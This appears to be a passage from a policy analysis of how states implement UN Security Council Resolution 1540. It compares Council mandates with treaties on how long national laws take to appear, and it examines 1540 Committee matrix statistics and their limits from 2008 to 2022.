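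Reporting can also improve coordination at home. To fill in the record, a foreign ministry has to ask the trade, finance, health and science ministries what they are doing, and the Stimson Center considers this coordination an important side benefit. It depends on someone doing the asking, however, and the study cites a survey of the Committee's national points of contact in which many respondents had trouble with reporting and were unclear about their own role. The survey reached 105 states and drew 34 replies.

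Aid is perhaps the most concrete part of the case. The Committee matches states that request help with possible providers, and a UN trust fund pays for workshops and training. VERTIC, a London-based treaty verification organisation, has written toolkits for drafting the necessary laws. The Stimson Center ran a pilot project in the Caribbean in which lawyers and students drafted prototype legislation for free. Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan reviewed one another's measures at a meeting in Dushanbe in 2017. A common legal duty makes such help easier to offer and accept, because the donor can present it as support for something the recipient already has to do.

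The Stimson Center acknowledges several weaknesses in the case. The Committee's experts may not approach a state unprompted or tell it which measures to take first. The resolution gives all its requirements equal weight on paper, so states tend to start with whatever they already care about or can most easily get help with. Governments with little capacity struggle to rank the many overlapping demands on them. The Stimson Center also provides some of the assistance it describes, and its study lists useful activities without measuring whether they brought any law forward.

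The 2022 renewal is also mixed evidence. All fifteen Council members voted for it, as the Associated Press reported, and it requires comprehensive reviews after five years and again before the mandate ends (VOV World, 2022). This is good evidence that the Council wants the work to continue. But Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022) calls the negotiations difficult. According to the United Nations' *9204th Meeting (AM)*, Britain was disappointed that one Council member's resistance had kept the new mandate from doing more to strengthen the Committee's support for implementation.

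Calling implementation a "long-term task" can also become an excuse. If any delay is consistent with a long-term task, the phrase doesn't help us judge whether implementation is going well. Ahlström worried in 2007 that this language might lead the Committee to become conciliatory and rely less on the fact that the duty is binding.

The phrase has also covered two kinds of work. In 2006 the Council was talking about states that had yet to pass laws, and that work could in principle end. In 2022 Ghana's representative called the task long-term because science and technology keep changing. By that reasoning, even a state with complete laws has to keep revising them. An early vote helps with those revisions only if governments can update their controls faster than they first adopted them.

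### Where the three views part

The three views agree on most of the dates. They disagree about four questions.

| Question | Speed view | National-law view | Long-task view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Council still faster once national laws count? | Yes, because the duty starts years earlier | Perhaps a little, perhaps not at all | Probably, but only over decades |
| Did the mandate cause the laws? | Often, especially in states outside the treaties | Seldom, since many laws have other origins | In part, through follow-up and aid |
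| Why were the laws late? | Governments neglected a clear duty | The text was vague and consent weak | The work is large and many states lack staff and money |
| Does early obligation have value of its own? | Yes, it closes legal gaps at once | Very little before enforcement begins | Yes, as a claim on governments and a basis for aid |

A fair comparison of speed between treaties and Council resolutions has to measure the time until states enact national laws. But the states least interested in a treaty never ratify it, so they are left out of any average of how long its parties took to legislate. Under a Council resolution, those states are still counted. A treaty can therefore look faster simply because it binds fewer reluctant governments.

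It is harder to show that the resolution caused states to pass laws. Ahlström reports that several states intended to rely on legislation that predated the 2004 vote. Later laws may also have other causes. For example, he credits the relatively good record on the Chemical Weapons Convention largely to a campaign by the treaty's own organisation, the OPCW. The strongest evidence would be laws passed after 2004 on subjects that no treaty required a state to cover, ideally with a bill or parliamentary debate that cites the resolution.

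The two views imply different patterns of delay. If weak consent was the main cause, states that objected in 2004 should have legislated late even when they had plenty of lawyers and money. If lack of capacity was the main cause, poor states should have legislated late whatever their diplomats said in the debate. Many developing countries belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, so the two groups overlap. Global totals therefore will not show which cause mattered more, but the histories of individual states might.

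The remaining question is what the duty is worth before any national law exists. In 2006 Orvania's prosecutors could not charge the trader, and on the national-law view that is nearly all that matters. But another government that learned of the shipment could have reminded Orvania of its duty and asked it to act, and Orvania's customs service might have held the cargo under ordinary powers, for instance over a false declaration. If governments have done this, the early duty has some value of its own; otherwise, its value depends on how much sooner it led to the statute.

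## How Resolution 1540 compares with treaties and other Council mandates

The three views differ on how much time a Security Council vote saves when the time needed to pass national laws is included. Comparing Council mandates with treaties on related subjects can help test these views, because the treaties had to be ratified and the Council resolutions did not. The table below gives the same five dates for four treaties and three Council mandates.

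The Nuclear Terrorism Convention obliges its parties to criminalise the possession or use of radioactive material to cause harm. The older convention on the physical protection of nuclear material at first covered mainly international transport, and the 2005 amendment extended it to material that a state uses, stores or moves at home. The Council of Europe's AI convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and leaves out national defence, so it is useful here only as a recent example of a treaty on AI. Among the Security Council mandates, Resolution 1373 deals largely with terrorist financing, and Resolution 2178 with people who travel abroad to fight or train with terrorist groups.

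In the table, "nearly all" means about nine in ten of the world's states, and "most" means more than half of the states the instrument binds.

| Instrument | Proposal or first talks | Adoption | Binding on the first states | Binding on nearly all | National laws in most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | September 1992 | 29 April 1997 | About 2005 | By 2013 |
| Nuclear Terrorism Convention | 1997 | 13 April 2005 | 7 July 2007 | Not yet | Unknown |
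| 2005 nuclear material amendment | 1999 | 8 July 2005 | 8 May 2016 | Not yet | Unknown |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 2019 | 17 May 2024 | Not by mid-June 2026 | Not yet | Not yet |
| Resolution 1373 | September 2001 | 28 September 2001 | Same day | Same day | Unknown |
| Resolution 1540 | 23 September 2003 | 28 April 2004 | Same day | Same day | By 2008 (chemical), by 2011 (biological) |
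| Resolution 2178 | September 2014 | 24 September 2014 | Same day | Same day | 47 states counted by December 2016 |

The last column is the least exact, because its counts measure different things. The date for the Chemical Weapons Convention marks when more than half of its parties had laws covering every basic requirement. The dates for Resolution 1540 mark only when more than half of UN members had a law against making the weapon in question, which is a much easier standard to meet.

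### The stage the Council removes

Ratifying the treaties took from under two years to almost eleven. According to the dates in Ahlström, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. The Biological Weapons Convention took almost three years from April 1972, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took four years and three months from January 1993. The nuclear material amendment was the slowest. It could take effect only once two-thirds of the parties to the original convention had ratified it, and that number rose from about 75 in 2005 to 102 in 2016 as more states joined the convention.

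States spent some of that time writing laws. The US Senate approved the amendment in 2008, but the United States did not ratify it until July 2015, after Congress had enacted the criminal offences it required. The statute was therefore in place before the treaty duty began, and an earlier duty from the Council might not have led Congress to pass it any sooner.

The AI convention is still at the ratification stage. It takes effect about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, as BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), which also announced the European Union's ratification on 15 May. But Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government database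 entry that already includes Albania's signature, gives no date on which the convention binds the EU. So more than two years after its adoption, the convention does not yet bind anyone, and the waiting period means it cannot do so before the autumn of 2026.

A Council vote skips all of this, but states must still legislate. Figures on the Chemical Weapons Convention allow a rough estimate of how long that takes. *Achieving Effective Action on Universality and National Implementation* (Spence, 2005) reports that 70 of 145 parties had told the OPCW, the convention's implementing body, about their implementing measures by October 2002, and 94 of 154 had done so a year later. The share therefore passed half around six years after the convention entered into force.

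Laws against making biological weapons are the better comparison for Resolution 1540, because no organisation like the OPCW was pressing states to pass them. The 1540 Committee recorded such laws in 86 of 192 UN members in 2008 and in 112 by 2011, so it took between four and seven years after the vote for half of the members to have them.

The two periods are about the same when counted from the day the duty began. From the adoption of the text, the Chemical Weapons Convention took ten or eleven years and Resolution 1540 took four to seven. The difference is roughly the length of the convention's ratification stage, as one would expect if the Council removes ratification but does little to shorten implementation. The comparison is rough because parties to the convention had more than four years' notice before the duty began, and some states had laws on biological weapons long before 2004.

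Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can amend its annex of listed chemicals without ratification. This process closely resembles a Council vote, so it gives a cleaner test. In November 2019 the parties added several families of nerve agents, including the Novichok group, and the change became binding on all of them on 7 June 2020.

Five years later, 82 of the 193 parties had implemented the change nationally, according to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Another 12 were working on it. The remaining 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW that they had, including 27 with no reported law to amend. Even among the 166 parties that had a law, only about half had updated it.

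Whether a country had to amend its rules depended on how it had drafted its original statute. Some laws refer directly to the convention's own list, so a change to the list can take effect without any action by parliament. Others copy the chemicals into the statute, a regulation or a national control list, and the country then has to amend the copy. The 82 include countries where the change was automatic, so fewer than 82 acted within five years.

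### The chemical convention's own lag

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is much more explicit about national law than most treaties. Each party must pass criminal laws that cover private persons, apply them to its own nationals abroad, set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW, and report its measures.

Even so, Spence found that only 39 of 145 parties had laws covering all the key areas in October 2002, more than five years after entry into force. By December 2004 the number was 52 of 166. The share rose only from 27% to 31%, partly because 21 states had joined in the meantime and most new parties had no law ready. Of the 52 parties with full legislation, 23 belonged to the group of Western states and four to the African group.

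In October 2003 the parties adopted an action plan under which all of them should have the necessary laws by November 2005. OPCW staff distributed a kit for drafting legislation, organised a network of legal experts, commented on bills and visited capitals. By October 2004 they had helped up to 60 states. But only 46 parties had told the OPCW what steps they would take or by when, and the organisation could not follow up regularly after a first visit. Its Director-General called progress slow.

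Not all parties met the deadline. When the OPCW began using new criteria in 2013, 107 parties had laws covering all the basic requirements, 35 had partial laws and 47 had reported none. By July 2025, 130 had laws covering all the basic requirements, 36 had partial laws and 27 had reported none. The number of fully covered parties therefore rose by 23 in twelve years, or about two a year.

At its members' request, the OPCW has published annual reports on national laws since 2009. It now also sends reminders to individual governments, pairs national authorities with more experienced ones and runs meetings where officials look for gaps in their own legislation. In 2024–25 it arranged a programme to convince four senior decision-makers from one state that the law mattered and to advise them on getting a bill adopted. Of the 27 parties without a reported law, 25 have told the OPCW about a draft,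 though some drafts have been stuck for years. Only nine of the 27 answered its 2025 request for an update.

This record counts against the argument that weak consent made states slow to carry out Resolution 1540. Every party to the chemical convention chose to join it. They had a clear text, a list of chemicals, a professional secretariat and, for a time, a deadline, yet a third of them still lack complete legislation 28 years after the convention took effect. Consent may help a little, but states would probably still have been slow to carry out Resolution 1540 even if every government had negotiated the text.

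### Did the chemical treaty cause the chemical laws?

If treaties caused most of the relevant laws, Resolution 1540 deserves less credit for them. The 1540 Committee's 2011 data allow a test of this, because the resolution imposes the same duties for chemical and biological weapons, while the treaties on those weapons differ. The Biological Weapons Convention requires its parties to take "necessary measures" at home but does not expressly require criminal laws, and it has no inspectors or equivalent of the OPCW.

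In 2011, 135 states had laws against making chemical weapons and 112 had laws against making biological ones. Taken alone, this gap of 23 is consistent with the idea that the chemical convention prompted much of the legislation on chemical weapons, but the figures for other acts are more informative.

| Act that national law prohibits | Chemical | Biological | Chemical lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 140 | 104 | 36 |
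| Use | 150 | 115 | 35 |
| Stockpiling | 134 | 103 | 31 |
| Manufacture | 135 | 112 | 23 |
| Financing | 128 | 121 | 7 |
| Transport | 50 | 52 | −2 |
| Activities involving means of delivery | 54 | 90 | −36 |

For the first four acts in the table, all expressly banned by the chemical convention, many more states have a recorded law covering chemical weapons than biological weapons. The gap almost disappears for transport and financing, which the convention does not mention. For means of delivery, more states have a recorded law covering biological weapons. The biological convention uses the phrase "means of delivery", while the chemical convention uses "munitions and devices". It looks as though many legislatures copied the wording of whichever treaty they were implementing, and the Committee's experts then found the matching words in the statute.

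The two totals for financing are close for a different reason. The Committee says that many states relied on existing laws against terrorism and money laundering, or on the 1999 convention against terrorist financing. Those laws apply to any kind of weapon. Many states also relied on general terrorism laws to cover accomplices and assistance, particularly for biological and nuclear weapons, while others used new provisions passed under the chemical convention.

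Bans on transport are the nearest measure of what Resolution 1540 achieved by itself, because neither treaty names transport. Seven years after the vote, only about a quarter of UN members had a recorded ban on transporting either type of weapon. This figure may understate the resolution's effect, since a broad offence of transferring or possessing a weapon might cover transport without naming it. The resolution may also have pushed governments to pass laws the treaties already required. Spence writes that it boosted the OPCW's campaign, but he does not identify any laws that resulted.

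It is harder to say which feature of the chemical convention produced the lead. The inspectorate may explain legislation mainly in countries with a chemical industry. Their governments have to declare relevant factories and admit inspectors, so they need legal powers to obtain information from companies and give inspectors access to sites. This does much less to explain a criminal ban in a small state with no factories to inspect, where the duty to pass penal laws and the OPCW's help with drafting seem more likely causes.

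The dates also suggest that the inspectorate was not enough on its own to bring about legislation. It had been at work for more than seven years when Spence found that fewer than a third of the parties had full legislation. Most of the growth came later, after the action plan of October 2003 and Resolution 1540 of April 2004. These came only six months apart, so national totals cannot show how much each contributed. Ahlström credits the action plan, which is plausible, but the resolution could account for part of the growth.

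Treaty membership may matter as much as any of this. In 2011 the chemical convention had 188 parties and the biological convention about 163. Dividing the number of laws against manufacture by the number of parties gives about 72 per cent for chemical weapons and 69 per cent for biological ones. For transfer, the same calculation gives 74 and 64 per cent. The chemical convention's larger membership could therefore explain most of its lead on manufacture but less of its lead on transfer. The calculation is crude, since states outside a treaty can have laws too.

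The changes between 2008 and 2011 suggest that a common factor also raised all the figures. Recorded laws against manufacture rose by 30 for chemical weapons, 26 for biological weapons and 18 for nuclear weapons. An OPCW campaign cannot explain the biological increase, but either Resolution 1540 or better record-keeping can. By then the Committee's experts had prepared matrices even for states that had never reported, so an old statute that an expert found in 2010 would appear in these totals as a new law.

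The evidence supports a limited version of the national-law view. Treaties appear to have shaped much of the chemical legislation, and terrorism laws much of the financing legislation. The increase in biological legislation is the best sign in these data that the resolution caused new laws, though it is not proof.

### Were Resolutions 1373 and 2178 faster?

Resolution 2178 seems to have produced laws quickly in the countries that responded. Human Rights Watch (2015) counted at least 33 countries that had adopted laws, decrees or policies on foreign fighters since 2013, 24 of them in the year after the vote. *Foreign Terrorist Fighter Laws* (Human Rights Watch, 2016) put the number at 47 or more by December 2016. Under Resolution 1540, recorded laws against making biological weapons rose by 26 in three years. This comparison somewhat favours Resolution 2178, because the count of 33 includes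 decrees and policies as well as laws.

After two years the figure was still only about a quarter of UN members. In December 2015 the UN's own assessors called the lack of criminal laws a major shortfall in all seven regions they covered, which included the Sahel, South-East Asia and the countries around Syria and Iraq. Few states had comprehensive offences, and many used existing laws that might not stop people from travelling (UN Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate, *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2178 (2014)*, 2015). Enforcement was further behind. *Countering Foreign Terrorist Fighters*, an undated update from the Global Coalition fighting Islamic State, lists 40 countries with new or updated laws but only 20 that had successfully prosecuted anyone.

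There is good evidence that states reported quickly under Resolution 1373, but much less evidence of when they passed laws. Twenty years after the vote, the United Nations' *Global survey of the implementation of Security Council resolution 1373 (2001)* (2021) found that states were increasingly amending their laws on terrorist financing, and that many did not use the new laws consistently or fully. The early reports are not enough to conclude that states passed laws faster than under Resolution 1540.

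Political pressure is the most obvious reason some countries moved quickly. Islamic State had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria only months before Resolution 2178, and thousands of foreigners had gone to join it. Governments had their own reasons to act, and nine of the 33 countries in the 2015 count had acted before the Council voted. Human Rights Watch nevertheless judges that most of the measures were meant to comply with the resolution. Both explanations may be right, since a minister who already wanted a new offence could use the Council's decision to get it through parliament. But pressure was evidently not enough in the countries nearest the fighting, where the UN's assessors found the same gaps as elsewhere.

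Resolution 2178's duties were also narrower. A government can carry out the resolution's criminal-law part by adding a few offences to its penal code, which its existing police and courts can apply. Resolution 1540 requires criminal laws too, along with the much more demanding controls in its paragraph 3. But Resolution 2178 left "terrorism" undefined, and Human Rights Watch found that governments had written dangerously open-ended definitions. Some of the speed may have come from not defining the term carefully.

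Outside reviewers added to the pressure on governments to implement Resolution 1373. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, reviews countries' laws and publishes lists of countries that fall short. Morse, in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), argues that these lists can lead banks and investors to restrict capital, which gives governments a reason to change their policies. Case-Ruchala and Nance, in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (2020), repeated Morse's statistical tests with more complete data on cross-border bank liabilities, and the effect disappeared.

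Their result weakens the claim about markets, but the reviews may still matter, because a finance minister can fear a listing whether or not investors would react to it. The UN survey attributes the amended financing laws to Council resolutions, recommendations after UN visits and FATF reviews, without specifying how much each contributed. The laws therefore cannot be attributed to the Council's vote alone.

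The best evidence on the role of existing statutes comes from Resolution 1540 itself, because all its duties were adopted in the same vote and under the same Council authority. Between 2008 and 2011, the number of states with a recorded law against financing biological weapons rose from 64 to 121, while the number with legal measures for the physical protection of biological materials rose only from 39 to 46. Terrorism and money-laundering laws already covered much of the financing duty, whereas physical protection often required new rules for laboratories and storage sites. Some of the 57 additional financing laws may not have been new, since a state could add to its total by citing a statute it already had.

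## What the implementation record from 2004 to 2026 shows

Every worldwide figure on Resolution 1540 includes some old statutes counted as new laws, because the 1540 Committee's experts compile the record from whatever reports and official documents they can find. By that record, states had 48% of the possible measures in place in 2016, twelve years after the resolution was adopted, and probably about 54% in 2022. States submitted their first reports to the Committee much faster than they put these measures in place. Laws against making or using the weapons have spread further than controls on exports and laboratories.

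### How the experts fill in a matrix

The 1540 Committee has kept a matrix for each UN member since early 2005. Its undated web page, *1540 Matrices*, describes the procedure. The Group of Experts drafts the matrix, mainly from the state's own reports, and adds other official information, such as what the government has told other intergovernmental organisations. The state can comment on the draft. Once the two sides agree on the contents, the Committee approves the matrix and publishes it if the state consents.

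The matrix has fields for each obligation and each type of weapon, usually one for the law and one for its enforcement. For example, one field records whether the law forbids non-State actors from making biological weapons, and the next records whether the state has penalties or other means to enforce the ban. The enforcement entries seem to rest largely on penalties written into law, so they are poor evidence that anyone has inspected a laboratory or prosecuted a smuggler.

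| Entry | What it means |
|---|---|
| X | The experts found evidence of a measure relevant to the field |
| ? | The laws or measures cited may not be directly relevant, or the references are incomplete |
| NA | The state has specified in a legally binding instrument that it has no such materials or facilities |
| Blank | There is too little information for an X or a question mark |

The Committee warns that an X in a matrix does not necessarily mean the state has fully met the obligation, and that the matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance. A blank is even harder to interpret. In 2009 Orvania had a statute on export controls but no control list. If it had sent the statute to the Committee, the experts could have correctly put an X under export law and left the control list blank. If it had sent nothing since its 2004 report, and the experts could not find the statute elsewhere,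 they would have left both fields blank, although only the control list was missing.

### First reports

The 1540 Committee had received 59 first reports by the October 2004 deadline and 168 by April 2011. Five years later it had 176, according to the Committee's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016, S/2016/1038). Seventeen states had still not submitted one, 13 of them in Africa.

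By March 2022, 185 states had sent a first report. No state sent one in the following year, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2023). In June 2024 the Committee wrote to the eight remaining states, and its chair met several of them during the year. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025), delivered that August, still gave the total as 185, as did Security Council Report in March 2026.

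Ninety-six percent of UN members have reported at least once. This is the most favorable figure in the record but probably the least informative, because a state can report without having any of the laws the resolution requires, as Orvania did.

States have also sent far fewer reports over time. By April 2016 the 1540 Committee had received 430 first and later reports, 331 of them between 2004 and 2008 and only 80 in the five years from April 2011, or 16 a year. By August 2025 the total was 539, an average of about 12 a year since 2016. Of the 176 states that had reported by 2016, 63 had sent only a first report.

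This matters for the matrices because they depend mainly on those reports. For the 2016 review, the experts had to rely increasingly on official information from open sources. That probably favours countries that publish their laws online in a widely read language. A small state with an unpublished regulation and no recent report may appear to have implemented less than it has.

### Laws against the weapons

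According to the summary of the 1540 Committee's 2011 report, at least 140 states had laws to prohibit the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, up from 65 in 2006. This can be misread to mean that 140 states had banned non-State actors from dealing in all three types of weapon.

The detailed tables in the same report make this doubtful. No nuclear prohibition appears in more than 125 matrices, and no biological one in more than 121. Only three prohibitions appear in at least 140, and they cover the use of chemical weapons, their transfer and assistance with them. The headline figure could still be right if the experts counted every state that had banned at least one act involving at least one of the weapons, but it would then measure how many states had begun to legislate.

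The Committee also wrote that the number of states with at least one measure penalising non-State actors' involvement in the prohibited activities rose from 63 in 2008 to 166 by 2011. The 2008 figure is hard to explain, because elsewhere in the report the Committee counted 96 states that already had at least one enforcement measure against chemical weapons that year. The number for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together cannot be lower than the number for chemical weapons alone. The figure of 63 may cover only what states had reported themselves, or it may be a slip, since the report also gives 63 as the number of states with measures in 30 fields or fewer. Either way, the apparent gain of 103 states in three years is too large. For chemical weapons alone, the gain was 51, from 96 to 147.

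The summary also puts the number of states with legal frameworks on the manufacture and production of nuclear materials at more than 120. The closest figures in the tables are 164 states that required producers to account for such materials, 81 that required producers to secure them during production, and 115 that banned non-State actors from making nuclear weapons.

The tables are more reliable than the summary because each entry refers to a specific act. The figures below, from the 2011 and 2016 reports, show how many states had a recorded law against some of these acts.

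| Prohibited to non-State actors | 2008 | 2011 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making nuclear weapons | 97 | 115 | 146 |
| Making chemical weapons | 105 | 135 | 161 |
| Making biological weapons | 86 | 112 | 129 |
| Transporting chemical weapons | 31 | 50 | 106 |
| Activities involving means of delivery, nuclear | 30 | 39 | 41 |
| Activities involving means of delivery, chemical | 46 | 54 | 116 |

Bans on making the weapons continued to spread after 2011, though more slowly for biological weapons. Bans on making biological weapons spread to 26 more states in the three years to 2011 and to 17 more in the next five. By 2016, 64 UN members still had no recorded law against making biological weapons.

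Recorded bans on transport more than doubled between 2011 and 2016 for chemical weapons, and rose from 52 to 97 for biological ones. Neither the chemical nor the biological convention names transport as a prohibited act, so this increase is better evidence that the resolution itself led to laws than anything in the 2011 data, unless the experts had begun to count broader offences as covering transport.

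Laws on nuclear means of delivery hardly changed. The 1540 Committee says this is partly because the existing treaties on nuclear weapons and terrorism do not cover means of delivery.

### The average state, and the states far from it

The 2011 report counted measures across 313 of the matrix's 382 fields, which gives a broader picture than any single prohibition. It left out the fields for general statements, treaty membership, assistance and anything labelled "other". The average state had measures in 93 of the 313 fields in 2008 and 128 by 2011.

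The 2016 report restated the 2011 average as 134, but out of 330 fields. This makes almost no difference to the share, which is 41% on either basis. Shares are easier to compare than counts here, because the Committee set the new figure of 134 beside the old 2008 figure of 93 and so slightly exaggerated the growth between them.

| Year | Average recorded measures per state | Fields counted | Share |
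|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 93 | 313 | 30% |
| 2011 | 128 | 313 | 41% |
| 2011, restated | 134 | 330 | 41% |
| 2016 | 159 | 332 | 48% |

In 2016 the experts had recorded 30,632 measures out of a possible 64,076. The second number is simply 332 fields multiplied by 193 states.

Few states were close to the average. In 2016, 110 of the 193 had 150 measures or fewer, while 17 had more than 300. States that started from a low level in 2011 caught up somewhat, gaining about 12 percentage points by 2016, compared with about 4 for those that started high. But regional differences remained very large, as these shares from the 2016 report show.

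| Regional group | All measures | Prohibitions | Securing materials | Border and export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 28% | 48% | 27% | 18% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 39% | 74% | 37% | 26% |
| Asia-Pacific | 41% | 61% | 33% | 36% |
| Eastern Europe | 80% | 89% | 68% | 82% |
| Western Europe and others | 85% | 89% | 72% | 90% |
| World | 48% | 66% | 42% | 43% |

In the table, "prohibitions" refers to the duties in paragraph 2 of the resolution, "securing materials" to those in paragraphs 3(a) and 3(b), and "border and export controls" to those in paragraphs 3(c) and 3(d).

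The gap between regions is smallest for prohibitions and widest for border and export controls, where the Western group had five times Africa's share. Latin America and the Caribbean had more prohibitions than the Asia-Pacific group but fewer trade controls. Export controls need far more staff than a criminal ban, so a shortage of staff and money would produce roughly this pattern. Differences in what countries trade could also explain it.

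The prohibitions account for nearly half of the measures added between 2011 and 2016, although they make up less than a quarter of the matrix. They cover 78 of its 332 fields, compared with 98 for securing materials and 156 for border and export controls. Over that period, the prohibitions rose by 15 percentage points, while the other two groups rose by 5 each.

### Biological materials in a port like Orvania's

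The trader who shipped equipment for growing bacteria would have had to get past several different controls, and states were much more likely to have some of them than others. The 1540 Committee gives these numbers of states with a recorded legal measure for biological materials:

| Measure | 2011 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Border controls | 167 | 176 |
| Controls on financing illicit trade | 35 | 109 |
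| Export control law | 113 | 103 |
| Export licensing | 87 | 83 |
| Control list for materials | 72 | 77 |
| Controls on brokering | 76 | 65 |
| Accounting for materials in production | 62 | 52 |
| Physical protection | 46 | 50 |

Almost every state had border controls in 2016, but only 77 had a recorded control list that included biological materials. In the other 116, customs officers may have had the legal power to open a container but no national list to check its contents against. Even fewer states controlled the transport services that carry such goods, at most 41 for any one type of weapon.

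The figures fell in four of the rows. The Committee attributes a small overall fall in the measures for securing biological materials to a "more rigorous interpretation" of the laws. A similar change probably explains the lower figures for exports and brokering, since it is very unlikely that ten countries repealed their export control laws in five years. The large rise for trade finance may overstate progress, because many of the 74 additional entries, as with the bans on financing the weapons themselves, may rest on laws against money laundering and terrorist financing.

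Ten states make up about 5 percentage points in a single field, which is most of what the whole matrix gained between 2011 and 2016. A stricter or looser reading of the same statutes can therefore change the figures for one field as much as five years of legislation.

The Committee acknowledges that the 2016 totals include measures from laws passed before 2010 that the earlier matrices had missed, and that some measures recorded in 2010 no longer appeared in the matrices. The experts did most of the updating in 2014 and 2015, so laws passed shortly before the review may also be missing.

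### What "6% more" in 2022 probably means

The Committee's 2022 comprehensive review found that recorded measures had increased by about 6% since the previous review. The share of measures recorded was 77% for prohibitions, 51% for border and export controls, and 40% for securing materials. For biological weapons, the share across all duties was 50%, up from 42% in 2016.

The 6% increase could mean that the number of measures grew by 6%, which would raise the overall share from 48% to about 51%, or that the share rose by 6 percentage points, to about 54%.

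The Committee's earlier usage suggests the second reading. In 2016 it reported an "absolute" increase of about 7% since 2011. The average number of measures per state had grown by 19%, from 134 to 159, while the share had grown from 41% to 48%, so the 7% must be percentage points. But the Committee was not consistent. One paragraph of the same report gives a 13% increase in prohibitions on biological weapons, measured in percentage points, and a 32% increase in bans on their use, measured as growth from 115 states to 152.

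The 2022 shares allow another check. Weighting them by the number of fields each group had in 2016 gives:

(78 × 77% + 98 × 40% + 156 × 51%) ÷ 332 ≈ 54%

This matches an increase of 6 points, which is only an estimate because the Committee adopted a new matrix template in 2017, partly to reduce the number of fields. If the new template cut proportionally more prohibition fields than other fields, the true overall share would be lower.

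The share for securing materials fell from 42% to 40%. Given the experience with biological materials in 2016, this drop may not mean that states had weakened their controls. The new template or another change of interpretation could easily account for it. There is also little sign of progress on these measures, which are the ones that would keep a dangerous sample inside the laboratory.

### Drawing a straight line

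The share rose six percentage points in six years, or one point a year. At that rate, the remaining 46 points would take until 2068, and the share would be about 64% when the Committee's mandate ends in November 2032.

The date depends heavily on the assumptions, as a few alternatives make clear.

| Basis for the line | Points per year | Year it reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|
| All measures, 2016–2022, if 6% means points | 1.0 | 2068 |
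| All measures, 2016–2022, if 6% means growth in the count | 0.5 | About 2125 |
| All measures, 2008–2022 | 1.7 | 2049 |
| Prohibitions only, 2016–2022 | 1.8 | About 2035 |
| Border and export controls only, 2016–2022 | 1.3 | 2059 |
| Securing materials only, 2016–2022 | −0.3 | Never |

None of these is a reliable forecast. The annual rate has fallen from nearly 4 points between 2008 and 2011 to 1.4 between 2011 and 2016 and about 1 after that. Part of the early rise came from experts finding laws that already existed, which they can do only once. The remaining gaps may also be harder to close. But a regional campaign or a model law that many parliaments copy could speed up progress again. The 1540 Committee notes that Africa's 10-point gain between 2011 and 2016 coincided with more intensive work with African governments and the African Union.

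100% is also a doubtful end point, because a country without nuclear material has little need for detailed rules on guarding it. The Committee found that one UN regional group had about 500 civil nuclear facilities and another had four, and that groups with less nuclear energy had fewer measures for securing nuclear materials. It still included every field for every state in its total of 64,076, including any that the experts had marked NA.

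This objection is weaker than it looks. Leaving out all the fields on securing materials, for every weapon and every state, raises the 2016 share only from 48% to 50%. The prohibitions apply everywhere, because a terrorist group can try to make a weapon in a country with no weapons industry. The Committee thinks border and export controls also apply everywhere, since traffickers can send goods through any state, but that reviewers should allow for differences in what states make and export. A more realistic maximum might be around 90%, which 17 states had already passed in 2016. At one percentage point a year, the world would reach 90% in 2058.

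Missing information is the more serious problem. If half of the fields without an X in 2016 corresponded to real measures that the experts had not found or could not confirm, the true share would have been 74%. Half seems a generous allowance, given how much the experts had searched official sources, but the totals do not rule it out. The recorded share may also be too high, because an X may stand for a law that covers only part of the duty. For example, the Committee observed that many counter-terrorism laws require proof of terrorist intent, whereas Resolution 1540 does not.

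Despite these problems, some findings look secure. Even with the generous allowance, a quarter of the possible measures were missing twelve years after the vote. Prohibitions were well ahead of the controls that would stop a shipment in every region except the Western group, where the two were about level. These results favour the national-law view that a vote secures little quickly. The continued growth after 2011 fits the long-task view better, particularly for acts that no treaty had required states to ban. But the matrices cannot separate the effect of the Council's duty from the effects of treaties, aid or ordinary law reform.

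### Waiting for the 2027 review

The worldwide figures from 2022 are now four years old, and the evidence since then mostly covers activity, which is weak evidence of whether any parliament passed a law. The number of states with a designated contact person for the resolution rose from 142 in March 2023 to 157 in March 2026. The number that had submitted a voluntary action plan rose from 38 to 39 between March 2023 and August 2025. States made four new requests in 2024 for the Committee to match them with an aid provider, and none in 2022 or the first seven months of 2025.

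UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), the UN disarmament office's newsletter on the resolution, reports that six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, had enacted export control laws by the time of a forum in Manila in March 2026. The office presents this as considerable progress over the past decade, which it may well be. But five governments in a region of busy ports had yet to enact such laws almost 22 years after the Council adopted the resolution.

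Between August 2025 and March 2026, the Committee published its first technical reference guide, a voluntary guide on export controls. The Council had raised the idea more than 14 years earlier, and the guide would have been far more useful to a ministry drafting an export law in 2005.

New totals should come from the next comprehensive review, which the Committee has to conduct by December 2027. The preparations so far are as follows:

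- On 21 November 2025 the experts briefed the 1540 Committee on the matrix template and on preparations for the review.
- In December 2025 the Committee adopted a paper setting out how it would conduct the review.
- By March 2026 the experts had begun to update the matrices.
- The Committee invited states to send new information by the end of May 2026.

If the Committee changes the template again, the 2027 figures will be hard to compare with those from 2022, just as the 2022 figures are hard to compare with those from 2016. Publishing the new results under the old template as well would largely solve this. The 2016 report restated the 2011 average, so the experts can do this kind of conversion.

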